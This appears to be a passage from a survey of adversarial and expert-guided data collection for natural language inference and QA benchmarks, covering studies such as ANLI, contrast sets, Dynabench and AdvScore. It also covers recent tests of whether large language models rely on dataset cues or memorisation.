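When a model is in the loop, writers have to discover its weaknesses themselves. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead had linguists look for shortcuts in the incoming data and tell the writers how to avoid them. The experiment had three arms and ran for five weekly rounds, with about 3,500 NLI examples per arm in each round. Writers in the first arm received ordinary instructions, those in the second received new guidance from the linguists after each round, and those in the third received this guidance and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

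The researchers rated 121 workers on a trial task, then divided them among the arms partly at random while keeping the groups' starting skill similar. Three people did not want to chat, so the researchers kept them out of the chatroom arm. The numbers of workers who contributed in the three arms were 37, 30 and 32.

After each round, the linguists calculated which words best predicted each label and banned five to seven of them for that label. By the fifth round, writers could not use "no", "never" or "not" in a contradiction. The linguists also offered bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as using none of the premise's content words or reversing who did what to whom.

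One challenge was to use a banned word under a label where it was still allowed. Given a premise that inflation is supposed to be a deadly poison, "not a useful medicine", the writer produced the entailment "Inflation is not supposed to be a useful medicine." This is a counterexample to the negation cue, and the writer produced it on request, with no model to fool.

The linguists' guidance weakened the cues. Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in every arm as the training data grew, but significantly less in the two arms with linguists. The average link between individual words and labels strengthened in the ordinary arm and weakened in the other two. A simple classifier that used only the proportion of words shared by the premise and hypothesis beat always guessing the most common label by 9.5 points on ordinary data, 8.1 with linguists and 6.9 with linguists and chat. The examples also became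 harder, with RoBERTa scoring about 5 points lower on the checked examples.

Training on the data brought narrower benefits. In the last two rounds, models trained on data from the linguist arms did better on the HANS items where word overlap misleads, both when the hypothesis reuses words from the premise and when it copies an unbroken stretch of it. The difference was statistically significant only for a RoBERTa model that had first trained on MultiNLI. The linguists had consulted HANS, among other tests, between rounds to decide what to ask for, so the gain shows that they could repair a weakness they were already tracking. The three arms did equally well on MultiNLI's mismatched half and on ANLI, which the linguists had held out.

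The chatroom had no measurable effect on the data. An example cost about 38 cents with ordinary instructions, 50 cents with linguists and 60 cents with linguists and chat, if the experts' time is counted at $40 an hour. Writers attempted fewer than a third of the optional challenges, and more than half of those surveyed said they would have done more for higher pay. Parrish and colleagues therefore suggest larger bonuses, which might strengthen the effect.

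### Other changes to the writing task

*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), which critics of edited data cite on cost, is another comparison of this kind. Bowman and colleagues collected 8,500 NLI examples with MultiNLI's procedure and the same number with each of four variants. In two variants, annotators edited text already in the answer box, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence, to fit each label. In the third, they worked from whole paragraphs, and in the fourth, they wrote sentences that had to fit one premise but not another.

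This experiment was not randomised. Nineteen professional annotators did all the work, many of them under several procedures, and the procedures ran one after another. The annotators therefore had more practice and feedback by the time they produced the later datasets, which should have favoured the variants over the ordinary procedure that came first.

Editing a copy of the premise lowered hypothesis-only accuracy from 57.9% to 40.4% and largely removed the link between negation and contradiction. It did not save time or produce better training data. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise under every procedure. The researchers also trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tests. The average score was 72.2 with ordinary NLI data, 69.2 to 70.3 with the variants, and 67.3 with no NLI data.

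A large part of the lead came from one task, on which the model with ordinary data scored 76.9% and the others 65% to 68%. With XLNet, another pretrained model, the lead was only 0.4 to 1.4 points. The safest reading is that removing artefacts did not help with other tasks. Bowman and colleagues suggest that open-ended writing encourages a useful kind of creativity, and that this makes some artefacts acceptable.

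In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) compared ordinary writing with two procedures that paired sentences automatically, so that people only had to label them. They gave each procedure the same amount of annotator time instead of the same number of examples, which makes the comparison fairer when one kind of example is quicker to produce. Neither alternative did better than ordinary writing, on NLI or on other tasks.

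A randomised trial of ways to collect multiple-choice questions gave a similar result for training writers. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, compared ordinary writing with three other methods. In one, writers had to explain each question. In the other two, they went through several rounds of feedback from either experts or fellow workers, depending on the method, and only the best-rated writers continued.

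Expert feedback made the questions harder. On questions where people agreed unanimously on the answer, RoBERTa trailed human accuracy by 13.9 points, compared with 7.0 for ordinary questions. A model that saw the passage and answer options but not the question scored 52.0%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary questions, so there were fewer cues to exploit. Part of this effect comes from selecting good writers, since only a fifth of those who completed the training reached the final round. Requiring explanations, as ANLI also did for successful examples, did not help by itself. Almost half of the explanations in a sample were copies or near-copies of others.

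When Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the questions from one arm and tested it on the others, no arm's data was clearly better for training. With about 1,500 questions per arm, they could have missed a modest benefit.

### What the disagreements depend on

These experiments show that changing the writing task can make examples harder and weaken particular cues. Results differ on whether models trained on those examples do better on other data, and the number of rounds explains only part of the difference. In the twenty-round study, ordinary data was better while the datasets were small, but in the second question-answering study, adversarial data had a clear advantage with just 2,000 questions and a model that never changed.

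The studies also started training from different points. In the question-answering experiments, the models learned the task from the new questions alone or from the new questions plus a modest set of older ones. The twenty-round study added its data to a model that had already learned NLI from several large corpora. New ordinary hypotheses may have quickly taught that model the content of the ten paragraphs, while the harder ones took longer to help. This would explain why ordinary data did better at first, but nobody tested it.

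The task matters because each one needs a different kind of outside test. Reading comprehension datasets vary in how often their questions ask for a name, a date or a calculation, so training on questions that rarely ask for dates can lower scores on one test and raise them on another. For NLI, the most convenient outside test is MultiNLI, where many of the shortcuts that work on SNLI also work. Equal scores on MultiNLI after training on adversarial and ordinary data are therefore weaker evidence against adversarial data than the losses on BioASQ or TriviaQA.

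The number of examples per text is another obstacle to applying the twenty-round result. Ordinary data gave better results until each paragraph had roughly 150 checked hypotheses, and by the end the dynamic arm had almost 700 for each of its ten paragraphs. ANLI's training set has about 15 per context. Matching the dynamic arm's final number for each of ANLI's roughly 10,800 contexts would take more than seven million hypotheses. But the result may depend on the total number of examples rather than the number per text, in which case a dataset of ANLI's size would be large enough. An experiment that held the total fixed and spread it over ten, a hundred and a thousand paragraphs could test this.

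## What a score on a counterexample test means

Counterexamples that make poor training data can still make a useful test. But the scores depend on how people chose the examples as well as on the model, so they need careful interpretation. Experts who edit ordinary test examples can keep every valid edit, whereas ANLI's test sets contain only examples that fooled a particular model.

### Contrast sets

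In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that a dataset's builders should also edit some of its test examples by hand. The builders list the abilities the dataset is supposed to test, then slightly change examples from the ordinary test set in ways that target those abilities and usually change the label. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The rest of the wording stays the same, including any artefacts, so a model that relies on those artefacts will tend to repeat its original answer.

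The editors do not see a model's predictions while they work, because the predictions could lead them to target one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues accept trying a model on a few edits beforehand to decide which abilities deserve attention.

One of their contrast sets comes from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence states, correctly, that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. The editors made four false versions:

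- The dogs become cats.
- Two dogs become three.
- The dogs are of different colours.
- The sentence stays the same, but a different photograph replaces one of the originals.

A model that answers "true" every time gets one of the five right. A model that overlooks only the number of dogs gets four right, an accuracy of 80%. Neither gets credit under the consistency score, which is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model answers every example correctly, including the original. The score gets stricter as the sets grow. On a true-or-false task, a model that guesses at random gets both an original and one edit right a quarter of the time, but gets an original and four edits all right only one time in 32.

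Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. The scores are percentages, but the measure varies between datasets, so only scores in the same row can be safely compared.

| Dataset | Task | Edited examples (sets) | Original test | Edited examples only | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photographs | 994 (479) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
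| IMDb | Classify film reviews | 488 (488) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Decide which event came first | 401 (239) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Attach a phrase to the right word | 150 (150) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 217 (217) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need arithmetic | 947 (623) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
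| Quoref | Work out whom or what a text refers to | 700 (415) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 974 (974) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 339 (70) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Use common sense about time | 646 (646) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every model scored lower on the edited examples, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. In one UD English pair, the editors changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", to "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it belongs to "demanded". The model got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right, but its consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both right, was only 17.3%. In about 76% of pairs it got exactly one right, presumably because it usually attached the phrase to the same word both times. The same kind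 of model scores 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure, which doesn't isolate this weakness.

Models may score lower on the edited examples because those examples are harder. To check, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 originals from each of four datasets and an edited version of each. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (compared with 9.6 for the model), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Nearly half of the model's drop on Quoref may therefore come from harder questions, although the samples are too small to be sure. DROP and MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell furthest, have no human scores. Some of the DROP edits deliberately added a reasoning step, but the model scored higher on these (67.5) than on edits that changed the order of events (47.3), so the extra steps are not the main reason for its drop.

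For most datasets, an expert took one to three minutes per edit, so a test of 1,000 examples takes 17 to 50 hours. The sentence structure dataset was the slowest, at 15 minutes per example. At $40 an hour, a edit of one to three minutes costs 67 cents to $2, so experts are not clearly cheaper than the crowdworkers Kaushik and colleagues used. But a test needs far fewer examples than a training set.

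A low consistency score is strong evidence that a model has not learned what the dataset is meant to test, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has, because a few edits cover only some of the ways an example could change.

### Tests built from one model's errors

The test set for ANLI's first round contains only examples that BERT, the model in the loop, got wrong. BERT would therefore score zero on this set whether writers had fooled it in half their attempts or one in a hundred, so the score does not measure how often BERT is wrong.

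In the later rounds, writers wrote examples against several copies of RoBERTa, and a newly trained copy can get some of them right. Results from Nie and colleagues show that RoBERTa is still at a disadvantage. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two pairs of models. BERT and the first RoBERTa model were trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, while XLNet and the second RoBERTa model were also trained on FEVER and ANLI.

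| Test set | Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet, all data | RoBERTa, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | BERT | 0.0 | 47.6 | 67.6 | 73.8 |
| ANLI round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9 | 25.4 | 50.7 | 48.9 |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| MultiNLI, matched | None | 86.7 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 91.0 |

RoBERTa scores higher than the other two models on MultiNLI and on the round written against BERT, but lower than both on the rounds written against RoBERTa. Some of the gaps in round 2 are small enough to be chance, but the pattern is the same in all four comparisons. Over the whole ANLI test set, XLNet scores 55.1% and RoBERTa 53.7%. These totals don't show that XLNet is the better model, because the writers wrote no examples against it.

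To see how this happens, suppose writers could produce 100 valid examples in all. Models A and B each get 20 wrong, including 8 that both get wrong. Model C is worse overall, with 30 errors, but it shares only 6 with A and 12 with B. A test built against A consists of the 20 examples that A gets wrong, and a test built against B consists of the 20 that B gets wrong.

| Model | Score on all 100 examples | Score on the test built against A | Score on the test built against B |
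|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Models A and B are equally good, but each scores 60% on the test built against the other and zero on the test built against itself. Model C is the worst of the three, yet it scores highest on the test built against A, because most of C's errors are on examples that A gets right, which that test excludes.

### Criticism of such tests

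Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that testing models on examples written to fool another model rewards them for being "different without being better". For example, a developer could avoid all the text the attacked model was pretrained on, so that the new model makes different mistakes. The new model would score higher even if it understood language no better.

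They also object that the test loses coverage. If the attacked model handles simple comparisons well, writers can't fool it with them, so the test leaves them out. A later model that handles them badly then loses no points. On this view, finding examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark (a dataset researchers use to compare systems).

Bowman and Dahl set out four requirements for a benchmark. It should cover the full range of language that the task involves and contain no artefacts that let a model score highly without doing the task. Its labels should be reliable. It should be large or hard enough to detect real differences between models, and it should not favour models with harmful social biases.

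Adversarial collection could help with the third requirement, because a hard test can be smaller. A few thousand examples are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. Bowman and Dahl estimate that an NLI test of 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. They still want the difficulty to come from better design rather than one model's failures.

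One approach they consider promising is to collect data from crowdworkers and then have experts fill the gaps, as with contrast sets. They are wary of having experts write whole benchmarks, since experts may concentrate on phenomena their field already studies.

Bowman and Dahl do see a place for adversarial competitions, which would compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each model. In the invented case, writers would attack A, B and C separately. If they drew evenly from the 100 examples, they would succeed 20%, 20% and 30% of the time, which ranks the models correctly. However, people would have to write new examples for every model.

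In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of attacked model matters by repeating the selection with 18 models. Having people write examples against each model would have been very expensive, so they applied an automatic filter called AFLite to existing data. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations that a partly trained model computes for each example. It removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest.

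Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. The choice of filter also changed the models' ranking. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the model being tested, nearly every model fell several places and none rose.

Chance could also explain the unstable rankings. On the NLI tests filtered with strong models, all scores were between about 35% and 45%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When scores are this close together, a few lucky answers can change the order. On two multiple-choice datasets where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models tended to rank higher, though not in a fixed order.

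Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger models left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed. Such examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy against a single label doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Phang and colleagues then tested models trained on ordinary data on ANLI and the questions from *Beat the AI*, two datasets that people had written against live models. The results were similar but rest on less evidence. Examples written against stronger models were generally harder for all the models tested. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Because people had written examples against only two of the 18 models, Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about human-written tests. They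 advise researchers to evaluate many models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model that writers attacked.

### Mixed models, human checks and moving tests

Defenders of adversarial testing accept much of this. *Dynabench* acknowledges that examples can depend too heavily on the model in the loop and recommends attacking several models with different designs. ANLI's ensembles contained models of a single design, but the fourth NLI round, run on the Dynabench platform, used two designs.

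This makes the test fairer to the models in the loop, but not to other models. If half of the invented test consisted of A's errors and half of B's, A and B would each score 30%, which correctly shows them as equals, but C would still come first with 55%. *Dynabench* concedes that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet, and assumes that a varied group of good models is a reasonable stand-in for them.

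Phang and colleagues filtered existing examples without rechecking the labels, so ambiguous and mislabelled ones could accumulate. ANLI's human verifiers kept many such examples out of its test sets, so the finding about annotator disagreement probably applies less to ANLI than to filtered data. But verification doesn't remove the advantage of models whose errors differ from those of the model the examples were written to fool, because an example with a clear label can still expose a weakness that only RoBERTa has.

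A third answer is to keep replacing the test. Facebook launched the Dynabench platform for this purpose in 2020, and Meta AI described it as an experiment to see whether the field could measure its systems better and progress faster. Writers follow much the same steps as for ANLI, but the web page can also highlight the words that most influenced the model's answer. The platform started with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

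When a test changes from round to round, a new model may forget what an earlier one had learned, and scores from different rounds aren't comparable. *Dynabench* therefore recommends testing on all rounds and on good fixed datasets, perhaps with less weight on older rounds. It likens the situation to the regular machine translation contests, where researchers accept that scores from different years can't be compared. The paper also predicts that writers will eventually correct any bias by exploiting it. Shirali and colleagues' proof that progress over repeated rounds can stall gives reason to doubt this.

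In the hate speech project, trained analysts wrote entries meant to fool a model over four rounds. In the last three rounds, they also made minimal edits to about half of their entries to reverse the label. A test from outside these rounds provides some evidence about the result. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, which was higher than the models that HateCheck's creators had tested.

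The platform also reports how often people fool the current model, which avoids fixed test sets, but these rates can also be hard to interpret. *Dynabench* reports a rate of 33.2% for NLI, defined as confirmed errors divided by all examples, and a total of 170,294 examples. Almost all of these come from ANLI's first three rounds, where the rate was 9.5%. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 newer examples had fooled the model, the overall rate would be only about 10%. The 33.2% figure must therefore cover a smaller set of examples, possibly just the fourth round.

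*Dynabench* puts the cost at about $1.00 per validated ANLI example, compared with roughly $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. It argues that the higher price is worthwhile if such tests stay useful for longer.

Facebook no longer runs the platform. A notice in the original *Dynabench* code repository directs users to MLCommons, an association that develops benchmarks for machine learning. According to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, by 2023 the platform also hosted the leaderboards for DataPerf, a set of contests that included choosing which training data to buy. MLCommons later combined the two projects in one working group. In July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still described Dynabench as the group's platform. The page listed plans for three new tasks a year, but the group's goals also included finding a sustainable way to fund the research. It is unclear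 how much adversarial writing takes place on the platform in late 2026.

### Measuring difficulty against human ability

A low score for models is only interesting if people do better. AdvScore, introduced by Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measures this difference. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers are both people and models. The probability of a correct answer is:

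p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

In this formula, β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If skill equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. If γ is close to zero, the probability stays near one half for everyone, which may happen when a question is ambiguous and the "right" answer is a matter of luck.

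Sung and colleagues combine three quantities for each question:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin, μ, is the probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the probability that skilled models do, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The discount, δ, measures how much the estimated probabilities vary among the most skilled people. The bonus, κ, is larger for questions that separate test-takers well. It is defined using an integral over all levels of skill, which equals γ when γ is positive, so in that case κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

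Suppose that skilled people have a skill of 1, skilled models have a skill of 0, and a question has a difficulty of 0. If γ is 2, people answer correctly with probability 0.88 and models with probability 0.50. The margin is 0.38 and the bonus is 0.86, so with a discount of 0.05 the question scores about 0.68. If γ is only 0.1, the margin falls to 0.025, and the question scores about 0.03 even without a discount. Ambiguous questions therefore lose most of their score because their margin is small. The discount is a less reliable sign of ambiguity, because it also penalises clear questions that only some experts are skilled enough to answer.

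Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four datasets, using answers from people and from ten models released between 2020 and 2024. AdvQA, their own dataset, contains 182 trivia questions that skilled writers composed with live feedback from models. TrickMe contains earlier trivia questions written in a similar way. The task in FM2, the closest of the four to NLI, is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. Answering a Bamboogle question, such as what the capital of the second-largest US state is, requires combining two facts.

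| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin (μ) | Discount (δ) | Bonus (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

A negative score means that skilled models did better than skilled people. By this measure, FM2 and Bamboogle stopped being adversarial in 2022. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply as newer models were added to the comparison, while AdvQA's fell least. One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. GPT-4 answered "Russia" instead of naming its president, Putin.

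AdvQA's lead comes partly from how its creators built it. They started with 399 questions and removed those that an editor or the expert players found flawed. The writers also wrote the questions in 2023, three years after the oldest model in the comparison came out.

The scores also depend on which people took part. Teams of trivia experts and crowdworkers answered AdvQA, but only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. One person replied "No idea" to a Bamboogle question about who directed the highest-grossing film, while GPT-4 named James Cameron. The question may be easy for anyone who follows cinema, so Bamboogle's negative score partly reflects what its crowdworkers knew. This should be less of a problem for NLI, because the premise supplies much of the necessary information. But AdvScore requires many people to answer the same questions, and ANLI's verification step collected only two or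 three judgements per example.

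## How current large language models do on human-written counterexamples

ANLI and HANS date from 2019, when BERT and RoBERTa were the leading models. Today's large language models can do NLI from an instruction in a prompt, without first training on an NLI dataset. They also have an advantage on ANLI's later test sets, because the writers designed those examples to fool RoBERTa. A low score on these sets is therefore stronger evidence about a current model than a high one.

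### Scores on ANLI and HANS

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) reports the newest scores on all three rounds of ANLI. The researchers gave eight models each premise and hypothesis and asked them to answer in one word whether the relation was entailment, neutral or contradiction. The prompts contained no worked examples. Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and the others answered directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three test sets.

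| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 |

RoBERTa's ANLI score comes from the model that Nie and colleagues released, and its MultiNLI score comes from a smaller version. Three of the prompted models score about the same as RoBERTa on ANLI, or lower. But RoBERTa was trained on ANLI, while the prompts contained no ANLI examples. Grok's scores cover only the first 400 items of each test.

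The prompt also affects the scores. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 63% of MultiNLI pairs, about twice as often as it should have. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on MultiNLI here, but 91% with a different prompt in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). Low scores may therefore reflect a prompt that doesn't suit the model, as well as weak inference.

Worked examples help somewhat. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families on ANLI's third round, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The models scored 45.5 to 61.5 without examples and 50.4 to 66.8 with the best set of examples. Gemma 3 27B scored highest, with 24 examples. These figures slightly overstate performance, because each is the best of many settings. In *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues,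 2024), Llama 3.1 405B stayed below 70% accuracy on this round's development set even with examples. RoBERTa's original score on the round's test set was 44.4%.

Perez and colleagues also tested the six models on questions from *Beat the AI*. Without examples, the models had F1 scores of 38 to 56. With 41 to 56 short examples, they scored 58 to 69. Part of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since answering in a full sentence lowers F1 when the reference answer is a phrase.

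Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without examples in the prompt, above the crowdworkers' 2019 average of 76%. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 52%, about chance. Very small models still fail. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B with examples in the prompt.

A higher HANS score isn't always an improvement. When Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model more likely to answer "no entailment", which is the right answer for the half of HANS on which BERT fails.

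There seem to be no published ANLI or HANS scores for current Claude or Gemini models or for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 series, and no contrast-set scores for any model from 2025 or 2026. The low contrast-set consistency scores from 2020 therefore don't show how current models perform. Madaan and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers rarely report NLI results when they release a model. The strongest models may well score higher than Grok's 77.9%, and there is no evidence that ANLI is still hard for them.

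### Memorised tests or remaining cues

A model may score highly because it does the task, because it saw the test in its pretraining data, or because it uses a cue that remains in the wording. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* distinguishes between the last two explanations by damaging the text in 19 variations, which include removing all words of one kind, shuffling the words and deleting the premise. A model that recognises memorised items should do best on those that occur in its pretraining data, while a model that uses cues should do best when the damage leaves the cues intact.

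They measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy survives:

share kept = (damaged accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

On MultiNLI, removing every noun lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 87.8% to 72.8%. Chance accuracy is 33.3%, so the model kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%.

Damaged text also makes some models repeat one answer. On text without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI pairs and kept only 22% of its above-chance accuracy. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring answer, which raised the share of above-chance accuracy kept to 49%. They could not do this for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, whose answers came without scores.

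After this correction, the systems that answered directly, including RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy when nouns were removed from MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% when they were removed from ANLI. The two OLMo 3 models kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI, so size made little difference. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) found a similar contrast by replacing the text with graphs of its statements. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 9 to 14 points on ANLI. ANLI's longer premises may be harder to turn into graphs, so cues are not the only possible reason for the larger drop.

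Memorisation could also explain the contrast, because MultiNLI is older than ANLI and has had more time to spread across the web. The researchers therefore looked for the test items in the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They searched for sequences of 13 words:

- Premises turned up for 72% of items in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but for only 21% in MultiNLI. ANLI's early premises come from Wikipedia, so this shows that the data contain the source text, not the test.
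- Long hypotheses, which people wrote for the tests, turned up in only 1% to 4% of cases on both datasets.

They then compared how much accuracy four open models lost on items whose premises were found in the data with how much they lost on the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. They also asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill in a missing word. It succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MultiNLI, so it showed no special familiarity with the older test.

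Madaan and colleagues tested whether text shared with the training data inflates ordinary scores. They trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and compared accuracy on all test items with accuracy on items that shared little or no text with the training data. They found virtually no inflation on five NLI tests. This is weak evidence for ANLI, because almost every ANLI item shared at least one sequence of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with the training data, which left few items without overlap to compare.

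Both studies looked only for exact copies, so they would miss a paraphrased test. Companies don't publish the pretraining data of models such as GPT-4o, so outsiders can't search it the same way. On this evidence, memorisation is probably not the main explanation, but it may still have affected the scores in the first table.

### Newly written items

To rule out memorisation completely, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* used 368 items built from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided known cues, such as negation in contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the first style and 41.9% on the second. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without knowing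 the intended answers, and the study kept only items on which every label matched.

The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept without nouns, in per cent.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | New items, MultiNLI style | New items, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
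| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

None of the eight models could have memorised the new items, but all of them kept more accuracy on those in MultiNLI's style. The advantage reversed when the researchers reduced the items to nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no" and "never". The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% on the MultiNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. This reversal is the strongest evidence that the models use cues, because if one style were easier in general, they would have kept more accuracy on it both times.

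The sets are small, with 168 items in one style and 148 in the other, so a gap as narrow as DeepSeek's could be due to chance. Most items had only one human label, and the hypotheses without cues were longer, which may also influence the effect of removing nouns.

The results on MultiNLI itself are less consistent. When nouns were removed, Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo 3 models lost less accuracy on items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on other items. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the solvable items, and three other models showed no reliable difference. The researchers can't rule out that the commercially hosted models had memorised parts of MultiNLI or used cues that the hypothesis-only classifier missed.

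All eight models scored 93% to 98% on the undamaged new items without known cues. They can therefore do the task, at least on items this simple, even if they rely on cues when words are missing.

A model can also answer from knowledge it gained in training. The researchers deleted the evidence from BioASQ's yes-or-no biomedical questions, whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. Five models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, presumably by using medical knowledge. On ANLI, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance accuracy without the premise, which corresponds to a score of about 47%, similar to RoBERTa's after training on ANLI's hypotheses. The prompt contained no ANLI examples, so knowledge of the people and places in Wikipedia is a plausible source of GPT-4o's score.

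Grok 4.7 was the only model that kept about as much accuracy on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Reasoning may have helped it use what remained of the ANLI text, but one model and 400 items per test are not enough to establish this.

### Surface cues in tests of truthfulness

The same weakness exists in tests of current models. TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models could exploit its old multiple-choice format, for example by picking the odd one out, so a 2025 revision pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer for each of 790 questions.

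In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length, the number of negations and the number of hedging words. It used neither the questions nor the meaning of the answers, but it identified correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negation is partly a legitimate clue here, since the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens.

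They also cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to choose between the answers without seeing the question. The model reached 83% accuracy. That figure probably overstates the effect of style, because a language model can also use general knowledge to identify a false statement. The six-feature classifier can't, so its result is better evidence of surface cues.

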